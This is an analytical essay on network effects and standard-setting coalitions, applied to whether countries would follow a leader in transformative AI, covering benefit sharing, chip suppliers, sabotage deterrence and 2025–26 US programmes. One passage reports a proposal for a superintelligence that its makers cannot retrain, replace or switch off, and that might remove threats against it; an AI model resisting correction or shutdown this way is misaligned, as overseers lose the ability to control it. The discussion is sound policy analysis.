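The buyers in Arthur's example look only at how many people have already chosen each product. Buyers of a long-lasting product also care how many will choose it later. Suppose 1,000 people will eventually buy A or B, and all of them expect everyone to choose A. A's network will then be worth about 100 to each of them, while a person who bought B alone would get 3. Even those who prefer B therefore buy A from the first day, which makes the expectation correct. If they had all expected everyone to choose B, they would all have bought B instead.

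Katz and Shapiro found the same thing in a model of competing firms. With identical costs and identical customers, the market can end up with one seller or several, depending on what buyers expect. If they expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and "it will, in fact, be dominant."

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner model firms that use an old standard and can switch to a new one. If each firm knows that all the others would like to move together, they all switch. The last firm will follow if the rest have moved, so the one before it can safely move too, and so on back to the first. But if firms don't know what the others want, those that are only moderately keen to switch wait for a bandwagon to start.

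Suppose each of two firms gets 5 from the old standard, 7 from the new one if both switch, and 2 if it switches alone. A firm should switch first only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to follow. Both firms may therefore want to change standards but never do so. A government that would join a coalition if enough others did faces the same problem.

When a standard already has users, being the first to switch to a new one is harder, because the earliest to switch spend the longest time on a different standard from everyone else. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call the result "excess inertia". Conversely, newcomers may rush to a new standard without considering the harm to people left on the old one. A temporary price cut at the right moment can keep a rival out permanently.

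### Blu-ray and HD DVD

Nine electronics companies led by Sony announced the Blu-ray disc on 19 February 2002, and Toshiba and NEC proposed what became HD DVD that August, according to ABC News' *HD DVD vs. Blu-ray Disc*. Both discs held high-definition films, but neither played in the other's machines. Film studios wanted to sell discs for whichever player people owned, and people wanted the player with the most films.

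By late 2007 Sony, Disney and Fox were releasing films only on Blu-ray, while Universal and Paramount were releasing only on HD DVD. Paramount had dropped Blu-ray that August, reportedly in return for $150 million in incentives that it shared with DreamWorks Animation. Warner, which sold about a fifth of all home video in the United States, released films in both formats.

On 4 January 2008 Warner announced that it would drop HD DVD. Toshiba cut the prices of its players by up to half, but on 11 February the retailer Best Buy and the rental company Netflix sided with Blu-ray, and Walmart followed on the 15th. Toshiba gave up on HD DVD on 19 February, 46 days after Warner's announcement. Toshiba (2008) maintained that HD DVD was "the best format for consumers". Universal and Paramount switched to Blu-ray within days.

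Warner expected to sell more discs once customers stopped waiting to see which format would win, and so did the retailers. Warner had no reason to fear Sony, and none of these companies needed to take anything from the others. The speed of HD DVD's collapse fits the theory well, but Sony had helped bring it about by putting a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3 since November 2006, so millions of people owned a player whether or not they had wanted one. HEXUS, a technology news site, estimated that only 730,000 HD DVD units had ever been sold. It also noted that Blu-ray still had to compete with ordinary DVDs and downloads. Streaming later took much of the market the two sides had fought over.

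### Why the UNIX makers formed two coalitions

Customers who choose the same standard rarely harm one another, but companies that adopt it may then compete for the same sales. In the late 1980s several computer makers sold machines that ran UNIX, an operating system developed at AT&T. Their versions differed, so software for one often would not run on another. In 1987 AT&T began working with Sun Microsystems on a common version. Other makers feared that Sun would get the new version before they did. In May 1988 a group including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment set up the Open Software Foundation to write their own version, a move that would be called balancing if they were states. AT&T and its partners responded by forming UNIX International.

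In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, Robert Axelrod and colleagues (1995) tried to predict which side nine of these companies would join. They assumed that each firm prefers a larger alliance, because its standard is more likely to succeed. They also assumed that each firm prefers not to share an alliance with rivals, especially those selling similar machines to similar customers, because the rivals would benefit from the same standard.

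Suppose a firm can join one of two alliances. The first has members with a total size of 60, of which 40 comes from the firm's close rivals. The second has a total of 35, of which 5 comes from close rivals. If the harm from a close rival just cancels the benefit of its size, the first alliance is worth 20 to the firm and the second is worth 30, so the firm joins the smaller alliance.

As in the landscape model of European alliances that Axelrod built with Bennett, the prediction is any arrangement that no member would want to leave alone. There are 256 ways to divide nine companies between two alliances, and only two were stable in this sense. One of them put eight of the nine on the correct side:

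- Sun, AT&T and Prime, which the model correctly grouped together, with IBM wrongly added.
- Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, Apollo, Intergraph and Silicon Graphics, all correct.

Two random guesses would include one this accurate about once in 13 tries, so this is much weaker evidence than the European result. The other stable arrangement kept Sun apart from AT&T, and the two forces do not explain why it did not occur. The obvious reason is that AT&T and Sun had already formed a partnership, which the model leaves out.

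The market for UNIX did not tip while rivalry divided the firms. The two alliances merged in 1994, when Microsoft's Windows had become a threat to both. Linux, a free system that no company owned, later took much of the market. In *Open Source Standardization*, West and Dedrick (2001) argue that every owner of a standard faces a trade-off, because keeping control brings in more money per user but discourages others from adopting the standard or building on it. They attribute Linux's success to its programmers giving up control, which attracted adopters.

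### Whether markets settle on the worse standard

Many accounts of tipping start with the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's 1983 version, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the keys of an early typewriter from jamming, Remington produced the machine, typists learned the layout, and a better one, Dvorak, could never catch up. The other usual example is the VHS video recorder, which beat Sony's Betamax. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, still presents both QWERTY and VHS as inferior standards that won.

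The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this history. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found that the best-known evidence for Dvorak was a poorly designed US Navy study from the 1940s, in which August Dvorak, the layout's inventor, was apparently involved. A government study in 1956 retrained some typists on Dvorak and gave others more practice on QWERTY, and the Dvorak group did no better. As for video recorders, early VHS tapes could hold a whole film, unlike early Betamax tapes.

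They also object to the theory, arguing that an inferior standard should not survive for long if a better one has an owner who can profit by promoting it. Arthur's model rules this out by assumption, since nobody in it owns either technology or sets a price. Suppose in the earlier example that A leads by 40, so that everyone is choosing it, and that B's owner starts offering discounts. The next buyer who prefers A will take B for a discount of just over 7, which covers 3 for taste and 4 for the smaller network. The discount can shrink by 0.1 with each sale, and after 71 sales B leads by 31 and its owner can stop offering discounts. The discounts cost about 250 units in total, which is a small sum if thousands of buyers are still to come.

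A's owner could offer discounts too. But if B is better, its owner can expect to earn more from winning and so can afford to spend more. The argument is weaker where no one owns the better standard, or where the owner can't raise the money.

Users can sometimes organise a change of standard themselves. The economic history article *Path Dependence* points out that a railway gains from having the same gauge as the lines it connects with. Most railways in the American South had a wider gauge than those in the North. The southern companies were few enough to agree on a date for the change, and over two days from 31 May 1886 they moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track.

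*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) gives a better example than keyboards of an inferior technology becoming the standard. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which Cowan says engineers considered worse than other designs. The US Navy had developed them early for submarines, and the alternatives were years behind when electricity companies began buying reactors. Still, no one knows how the other designs would have performed after decades of similar investment.

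Predictions of tipping have also failed. The European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate other players, and Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, calls the arguments for that forecast "fundamentally flawed". Liebowitz and Margolis are convincing about the famous examples, but they do not deny that markets often settle on one standard. Followers still join a leader, but it is unclear how often they end up worse off than if they had all chosen a different standard.

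### Using more than one product

Tipping depends on buyers having to choose one product. Suppose, in the earlier example, that A has 100 users and B has 50. A person who prefers B gets 10 from using A and 8 from using B. If they can use both, they reach all 150 people and also have the features they like, which is worth 18 before they pay for the second product. Using both is the best choice if the second product costs less than 8. The person then counts as a user of B as well as A, so B's network keeps growing instead of shrinking. If enough people use both, it no longer matters to a newcomer which product has more users, because either one reaches nearly everybody.

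Economists call using several competing standards at once multi-homing. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) groups it with converters, which are devices or programs that let one product work with another. Both are easy for payment cards and messaging apps, and for a company that buys AI models from several suppliers. They were harder for high-definition discs, because players that could read both Blu-ray and HD DVD cost far more than ordinary ones. Studios could support both formats more easily, but HD DVD collapsed when Warner, the last big studio still releasing its films in both, dropped it.

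Leading firms therefore have a reason to block converters and insist on exclusive deals. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit customers, while small firms favour it. The leader can veto compatibility that requires a joint standard, but if an adapter is enough, a small firm can act alone, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines.

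A state can multi-home too, for example by trading with two rival powers or buying arms from both. It has to stop when one of them demands that it choose.

### Shared gains and divided gains

When one more person joins a standard with 100 users, each existing user gains 0.1, the newcomer gets 10, and nobody gives anything up. Jackals, however, divide a prize of fixed size. If four states plan to split a province worth 100 equally, each stands to get 25, and a fifth member would cut that to 20. The original four lose by admitting it unless it raises their chance of victory by more than a quarter, for instance from 60% to above 75%. If their chance is already above 80%, no newcomer can raise it enough to make up for the share it takes.

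A growing coalition of jackals therefore has something like a network effect, but only while the outcome of the war is in doubt. After that, each recruit is mostly another claimant to the spoils, whereas the owner of a winning standard still benefits from each new customer.

The UNIX makers fall between the two. They all gained from a widely used standard but competed for the sales it produced. They split into rival groups much as states with overlapping claims do. Serbia and Bulgaria were close rivals in the same sense. The comparison between states and markets works best when states want something they can share, such as access to a large market or protection by a strong navy.

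Users of a standard still have reason to worry about its owner. Suppose all 1,000 buyers in the example chose A. A buyer who prefers B gets 100 from A and would get only 3 by switching alone, so A's owner can raise the price by 97 before that buyer leaves. If the 500 buyers who prefer B could switch together, they would do so after a rise of 47. Much of the owner's power therefore comes from these buyers' inability to coordinate. Waltz's warning about joining the stronger side has a similar basis, since a victor's former followers may find no one left to combine with.

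In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers know that a firm without competitors will charge high prices, so they expect fewer people to buy the product and will pay less for it. A monopolist can therefore earn less than it would if it shared the market with a rival. It would gain if buyers believed a promise to keep its price down, but they have no reason to believe one.

Firms have some protection when a stronger partner changes the terms. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its personal computer, it insisted on a second supplier, and in 1982 Intel agreed to let Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) make its designs. A few years later, when its processors were dominant, Intel refused to share the design of its next one, the 386. AMD took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1992 it won damages and the right to use the technology. Hungary and Italy had no comparable body to appeal to when a stronger partner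 changed the terms for them.

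## Arguments about whether AI windfalls would attract followers

AMD could take Intel to arbitration because the two companies had a contract that courts would enforce. A government that relies on another country's AI has no comparable protection and may have much more at stake than a processor design.

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. One possible sign of it is "explosive growth", meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year, which is discussed in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Since 1900, income per person in the most advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year. An AI windfall is the very large economic or strategic gain that would go to whoever led in transformative AI.

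### What a leader could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things a leader could share: resources for building AI (such as computing power), access to finished models, and money. A leader could also offer military protection or a say in its decisions. These benefits differ in how much each new follower reduces the benefit to existing ones, and in how easily the leader can take them back.

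| Gain | Effect of adding a follower | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Small, if there is enough computing power | Yes, unless the follower has its own copy |
| Computing power | Less for everyone else | Yes, but less easily if the chips are in the follower's country |
| Revenue | Less for everyone else | Only payments not yet made |
| Military protection | Small, unless several followers need help at once | Yes, even in the middle of a crisis |
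| A say in decisions | Each vote counts for less | Yes, if no one can make the leader obey the vote |

Of the possible AI windfalls, access to models is the most like the network goods that make markets tip. A second country can use a model without taking it from the first, though both need chips to run it. Some uses become more valuable when shared. Dennis and colleagues point out that giving other countries AI for cyber defence could stop attacks that would otherwise spread across borders. A military lead is different because it consists of having something that others lack. The leader can use its lead to protect a follower, but loses part of that lead if it hands over the technology.

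### The case for joining

The argument for following an AI leader starts from the possibility that its lead will grow. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, argues that economic growth might keep accelerating after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. If two economies follow the same path one year apart, the leader is 3% larger when growth is 3% a year, 30% larger when growth reaches 30%, and four times as large when it reaches 300%. Davidson concludes that the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of world output.

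In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues (2025) expect that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest, so rivals will fall further behind until the leader can overpower them.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) finds that a lead can become permanent even without this kind of self-improvement. He models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In thousands of simulations with very different assumptions, either the trailing economy catches up or the gap keeps growing. In one illustrative case, AI is only as productive as a human worker, and each of the leader's advantages would shrink by nearly a fifth a year if nothing sustained it. The leader still pulls away over 20 years, because wide use improves its AI and the extra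 income pays for more hardware. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under control, and his simulations do not show how likely the trailing economy is to catch up in reality.

The speed of progress therefore matters a great deal. Sytsma cites a 2025 estimate that improvements in AI software had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months, and that automated research might shorten that period to one or two months. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so it has begun to contribute to its own development, though nobody knows how far this will go. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might develop slowly enough for states to adapt.

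Most governments could not lead such a race themselves. Writers on the subject call many of them "middle powers", which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as places that host no developer of the most advanced models but have some influence over how companies use those models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives them four choices: specialise in something others need, align with one superpower, pool their resources, or hedge by buying from several suppliers.

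The case for aligning with a superpower is that the follower gets protection and gets the best technology sooner and more cheaply. A follower with capital, energy or a useful location can also ask for favourable terms. Chatham House thinks aligning can be the most rational choice for a country that faces serious threats or has little technical capacity, but calls it "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access.

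Amadori and colleagues call the same choice the "Vassal's Wager" and think it is a poor one, because it succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and then respects its followers' independence. If each of these had a 70% chance, the chance of all four happening would be only about 24%.

But a government has to compare that figure with its chances if it stays out. Uncontrolled AI or a world war would harm bystanders too, so those dangers are more a reason to oppose the race than to refuse a patron. Backing a leader makes sense if a victorious leader would treat its followers better than everyone else, and if that advantage outweighs the risk of backing the loser.

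### Promises made in advance

A leader can make its generosity more believable by committing to it before knowing that it will win. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

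In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on the second bracket and $464 billion on the third, or $488 billion in all. Such a promise costs little when the company makes it, because the windfall is unlikely. If the company has a 1% chance of earning this much, they put the expected cost in today's terms at about $650 million, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American law would permit the promise, since courts judge a company's gift by its expected cost when it was made.

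The Windfall Clause would do little to attract followers. The money is for humanity in general, so a country would receive its share whether it had helped the leader, stayed out or worked for a rival. The share would also be small, because $488 billion divided among ten billion people is about $49 each. The clause might make other countries resent the leader less, which would give them a reason not to oppose the leader but wouldn't give them a reason to join.

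Dennis and colleagues discuss conditional benefits, which are closer to spoils. A leading state could offer models or money to countries that accept its safety rules, help enforce its export controls or support it diplomatically. They compare this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear technology. An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would have given member states a say in a joint project as well as a share of its benefits.

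Dennis and colleagues doubt that leaders would reliably deliver the benefits they promised. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 met it. A leader could also use the benefits to coerce recipients, or withdraw the benefits once a country depended on them.

OpenAI has already backed away from a promise much like the Windfall Clause. It had capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. As the company grew more valuable, it wanted to attract more investment, and in 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake in the company instead. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried mainly about loopholes and creative accounting, but a company may also renegotiate openly when the gains start to look likely.

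### After the leader has won

A leader with a decisive advantage might have no use for followers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such a lead could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy. A hierarchy has an authority that can enforce promises, but here that authority would be the state that made them. Amadori and colleagues say followers would have "absolutely no recourse".

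Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to do so. A leading country that traded freely and sold its technology abroad would probably help others keep up. Forethought, the research group that published his work, also points out that AI needs factories, skilled workers and local knowledge to produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If competing AI companies keep prices low, other countries could receive a large part of the gains just by being customers. They would then not need to choose a side unless the leading country made them.

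A very rich leader could also afford to be generous. If it produced 99% of world output and gave away 1% of that, it would almost double what everyone else had. But it would have no particular reason to limit this charity to the countries that once helped it.

Forethought considers two ways to bind the leader before it wins. The first is for its allies to demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States cut off their access to AI. This would work only while the threat was real, and a superintelligent AI might find a way to remove the threat. The second is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help anyone dominate the middle powers, and to ensure that the leader cannot retrain, replace or switch it off. Forethought admits that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to a machine, which Americans might consider insane. Outsiders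 would also find the promise very hard to check, because they would need to know whether the leader's government or its AI would prevail in a conflict between them.

A partial promise can be worse for rivals than no promise. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, rivals discover that a state is close to a decisive lead. The state offers them token concessions, they hold off for a few months, and it uses the time to secure its lead. The scenario is speculative, but Qin used the same method in ancient China when it offered land to Chu.

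### Rivals that sabotage the leader

Strong rivals may prefer to stop the leader in AI rather than follow it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would wait quietly while another gained a monopoly on superintelligence, because the leader would either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. They expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

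A rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage the training of its models, then openly attack data centres or their power plants with computer viruses, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think these attacks are much easier to carry out than to prevent. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in.

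This is a form of balancing that does not need an alliance. One capable rival can make the threat, so the leader cannot escape it by buying off most of the others. The threat also makes following less attractive, because the leader is less likely to win and a country that hosts the leader's data centres becomes a target. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "negotiated benefit-sharing", but as something that would come only after the great powers have relaxed their rivalry and agreed to develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. They treat the gains as a reward for restraint rather than a way to recruit allies for a race.

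Critics doubt that the stand-off would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may improve security so much that covert sabotage no longer works. Missile strikes would then be the only threat, and a government might doubt that its rival would risk a war by launching them.

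Few middle powers could help obstruct the leader. Amadori and colleagues think that none can reliably deter a superpower's AI programme, even those with nuclear weapons, because it would be hard to say which step in AI research would justify a nuclear attack. A few great powers might therefore obstruct the leader while many weaker states followed it or stayed out of it. As with Napoleon's followers and opponents, the number of states on each side would be a poor guide to how safe the leader was.

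Sharing benefits with rivals might weaken their motive for sabotage, since losing the race would harm them less. Dennis and colleagues warn that while sharing money leaves the leader ahead, sharing technology may bring a rival close enough that it decides to race after all.

### What the arguments take for granted

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the lead and about what followers have to offer.

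| Source | The lead | Speed of progress | What followers contribute | Can the leader bind itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe and colleagues | One company earns a visible share of world output | Any | Nothing | Yes, by a contract signed early |
| Dennis and colleagues | A few states are ahead | Uncertain | Diplomatic support, markets, help with export controls | Only weakly |
| Chatham House | The United States and China stay ahead | Gradual enough for long-term planning | Capital, energy, sites, market access | Partly, by formal agreements |
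| Forethought | The United States is ahead but may need help against China | Fast | Chips, sites, investment, diplomatic and military support | Perhaps, with great difficulty |
| Amadori and colleagues | It grows until it is decisive | Fast once AI automates research | Chips, for a few years | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivals can still sabotage it | Fast enough to alarm them | Chips, above all from Taiwan | Not by promises alone |

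The case for following is strongest when the leader is far enough ahead to make the winner fairly clear but still needs help. These conditions conflict because a larger lead tends to reduce the need for help. The formal models showed a similar tension, and in them leaders of moderate strength had the most reason to reward followers.

Data and talent hardly appear in the table, although governments often hope to offer them. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* lists talent, chips, energy and data centres as areas where middle powers hope to gain an advantage, but doubts that they will. Skilled people can move to the leader's companies without their government's agreement. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more hopeful about industrial data and robotics, which are harder to separate from the factories that produce them.

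### A chip supplier's choice

Chips are the clearest example of what an AI leader needs from other countries. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) describe a supply chain in which American companies design the chips and sell the design software, a Dutch company makes the most advanced printing machines using German lasers and optics, Japanese companies supply materials, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies manufacture the chips.

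Suppose a state makes chips that the leader in the AI race cannot yet make for itself. Winning the race is worth 100 to the leader. If the state supplies only the leader, its lost sales and the risk of retaliation amount to a loss of 6. These invented numbers illustrate how the bargain changes after the leader builds its own factories.

| | Leader needs the chips | Leader has its own factories |
|---|---|---|
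| Leader's chance of winning with the state's chips | 60% | 92% |
| Leader's chance without them | 40% | 90% |
| Most the leader can pay in advance | 20 | 2 |
| State's gain after its costs, at that price | 14 | −4 |

In the wars of the twentieth century, a state that waited before choosing a side could expect smaller spoils but less risk. A chip supplier that waits until the winner is clear ends up with nothing to sell.

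A supplier state gains from joining early only if it trusts the leader or gets paid in advance. A promise to pay after victory could be worth up to 20 to the supplier if the leader were certain to keep it. If the supplier thinks the chance of payment is below 30%, the promise is worth less than the 6 it would give up. By the time payment is due, the leader will have its own factories and little reason to care if the supplier is angry. The two can avoid this problem by agreeing on a price between 6 and 20, paid now in money, arms, or chips and models that the supplier controls.

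Forethought recommends an exchange of chips for access to AI, with both sides delivering as they go. This protects the supplier only while the leader wants more chips. If the leader's stock would have doubled every year, then a year after deliveries stop it has half the chips it would have had, and after two years a quarter. But it keeps every chip already installed, so cutting off deliveries slows its growth without reducing its existing power.

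Suppliers also have little time to use their leverage. Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace foreign suppliers within "a handful of years", and Sytsma cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory. Hendrycks and colleagues urge countries to build such factories at home, because an invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's supply of advanced chips. If superintelligence arrives before the factories are ready, a supplier may keep its leverage until the end of the race and then lose it almost at once.

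Even a supplier that the leader cannot replace may be unable to use its position as leverage. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the 2022–24 negotiations over U.S. efforts to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling certain chip-making machines to China. ASML has no competitor in the most advanced type of machine. Yet none of the American officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher measures, which they had held back from mainly to preserve good relations with allies. ASML depends on an American light source and on chips designed with American software, so a Dutch embargo would have hurt the Netherlands at least as much as the United States.

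Dylan concludes that a supplier needs to control something the leader can't replace, lose less than the leader if trade stops, and be able to survive the leader's response. The Dutch case isn't a full test of these conditions, since the government never made the threat and its survival was not at stake. But Taiwan would find it even harder to survive the leader's response. Forethought says that middle powers must be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses them access, and the Taiwanese government can hardly threaten to do that when China is the country it fears most.

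A state can also lose its leverage by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and according to the Bennett School (2026), South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers.

The suppliers would be stronger if they acted together. Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese factories can't replace one another, so a leader that won over one would still need the rest. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) urge such countries to go further and build advanced AI jointly before they become too dependent on the United States or China. The countries would then have to agree on how to divide costs and control, and a better offer from either superpower might still tempt any of them to leave.

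## What states and firms did in 2025 and 2026

During 2025 and 2026 the United States and China each gathered countries around their AI industries. Neither had a decisive lead, and both still wanted minerals, electricity, capital and customers from other countries. In the formal models, leaders offer the most under these conditions, so if governments do join for gain, some should have done so in these two years.

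### What would count as evidence

Governments seldom admit to joining a coalition out of fear, and nearly all say their agreements promote shared prosperity. A better guide to their motives is what a country would have lost by refusing, compared with its position before the coalition's leader approached it.

| Judgement | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Joined for gain | It accepted real obligations in return for something new, and refusing would have left it no worse off than before |
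| Joined from fear or pressure | The leader threatened to harm it or to take away something it already had |
| Hedged | It kept working ties with both sides, or paid for a way to manage without either |
| Balanced | It spent money or accepted obligations in order to resist a power it found too strong or too threatening |

A country that sides with the United States because it fears China is balancing, even if it is also joining the leading power. Western Europe did the same in 1949 because it feared the Soviet Union.

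Buying a product is weak evidence for any of these judgements. The buyer may simply have wanted the best or cheapest system, and it has usually promised nothing about its foreign policy. The US government approved the sale of more than 879,000 American AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), although the records do not confirm that any were delivered. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four of the Chinese companies that a congressional committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. The approvals do not show that these companies have joined the American side. In the other direction, Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen,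 a model made by China's Alibaba.

A purchase is better evidence if the buyer turned down a cheaper rival, or if the seller made it promise something about third countries.

### The American export programme

In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which aimed to get American AI adopted worldwide in order to strengthen alliances and "secure our continued technological dominance". The programme it created offers complete AI systems to foreign governments and companies. The administration has since replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its official documents, so the programme is now called American SI Exports.

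Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a group of companies led by an American firm must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications as one package. If the Commerce Department approves the package, US officials may promote it abroad, speed up its export licences and refer it for government financing, but they don't guarantee any of this.

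Buyers get a working system from a single group of suppliers, possibly with American loans, but come to depend on American companies for updates and replacement chips. The call bars Chinese companies from the supplier groups, even as subcontractors or local partners, and favours packages in which at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. These rules apply to the sellers, so a government could presumably buy an American package for its hospitals and a Chinese one for its schools.

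A country may also be able to include its own AI company in the deal. In exceptional cases, the Commerce Department will let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in packages for its home country.

By July 2026 the programme had attracted 78 applications, three times what officials had expected, according to the IANS news agency's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The applicants were groups of sellers who did not have to name a foreign buyer, so the figure is not evidence that 78 governments wanted to follow the United States. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

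The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. A second phase, in which companies apply for help with single deals, opened on 30 November. Those deals will show more about who is following the leader, because each will have a buyer whose alternatives and obligations we can examine. So far, the programme mainly shows what the leader is offering.

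### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, counts seven countries that signed its declaration in December 2025 and 25 signatories by August 2026. By the end of November the group had 26 member countries and the European Union:

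- in Europe, Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea;
- in the Middle East, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE);
- in the Americas, the United States, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay.

Taiwan, despite its chip factories, is only an observer, as are Canada and Estonia.

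Members have received little so far beyond contacts and a voice in planning. Officials came to the group's June summit looking for partnerships and investment, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The US State Department has announced a $250 million fund, or just under $10 million for each of the other members if shared equally. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish that any of this money had been spent.

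They have not given up much either. At the summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), it commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. That could matter to a country planning strict AI laws. In November, ten members signed another declaration in San Francisco, on protecting sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

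Joining requires little of a state, so motives are hard to read. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its statement on the second Pax Silica summit (2026), gives economic security as Japan's reason for taking part. This is believable, because China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over islands in 2010 and restricted exports of them worldwide in 2025. Japan is probably balancing against that threat. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) also mentions secure supplies but adds new opportunities for European business. Paraguay and El Salvador, which have no chip industry for China to threaten, more likely hope for investment.

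China responded through the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The signatories exclude China, but they are free to join Chinese groups, and at least one has.

### Singapore and the new chip rule

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later the US government began requiring a licence for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule, citing the risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports.

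The rule goes further than anything in Pax Silica toward making countries choose sides. Any data centre in the world that uses advanced American chips now needs a licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The bureau also says it will consider import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

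This is pressure by the standard set out above, since countries that refuse to cooperate may lose access they already had. Singapore joined Pax Silica eleven months earlier, so this pressure can't explain why it joined. It does suggest that early followers shouldn't count on better treatment. If Singapore now polices its data centres more strictly, fear of losing chips will be the obvious explanation.

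### Chips for the Gulf

In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf states, partly because it worried that the chips would end up in China. In May 2025 President Trump toured the region and announced plans to sell Gulf states very large numbers of these chips. The UAE would get an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, part of it run by American companies. In return, it promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Saudi Arabia launched a state AI company, Humain, which ordered American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department granted the first licences for the two countries' own companies, which were modest and allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each.

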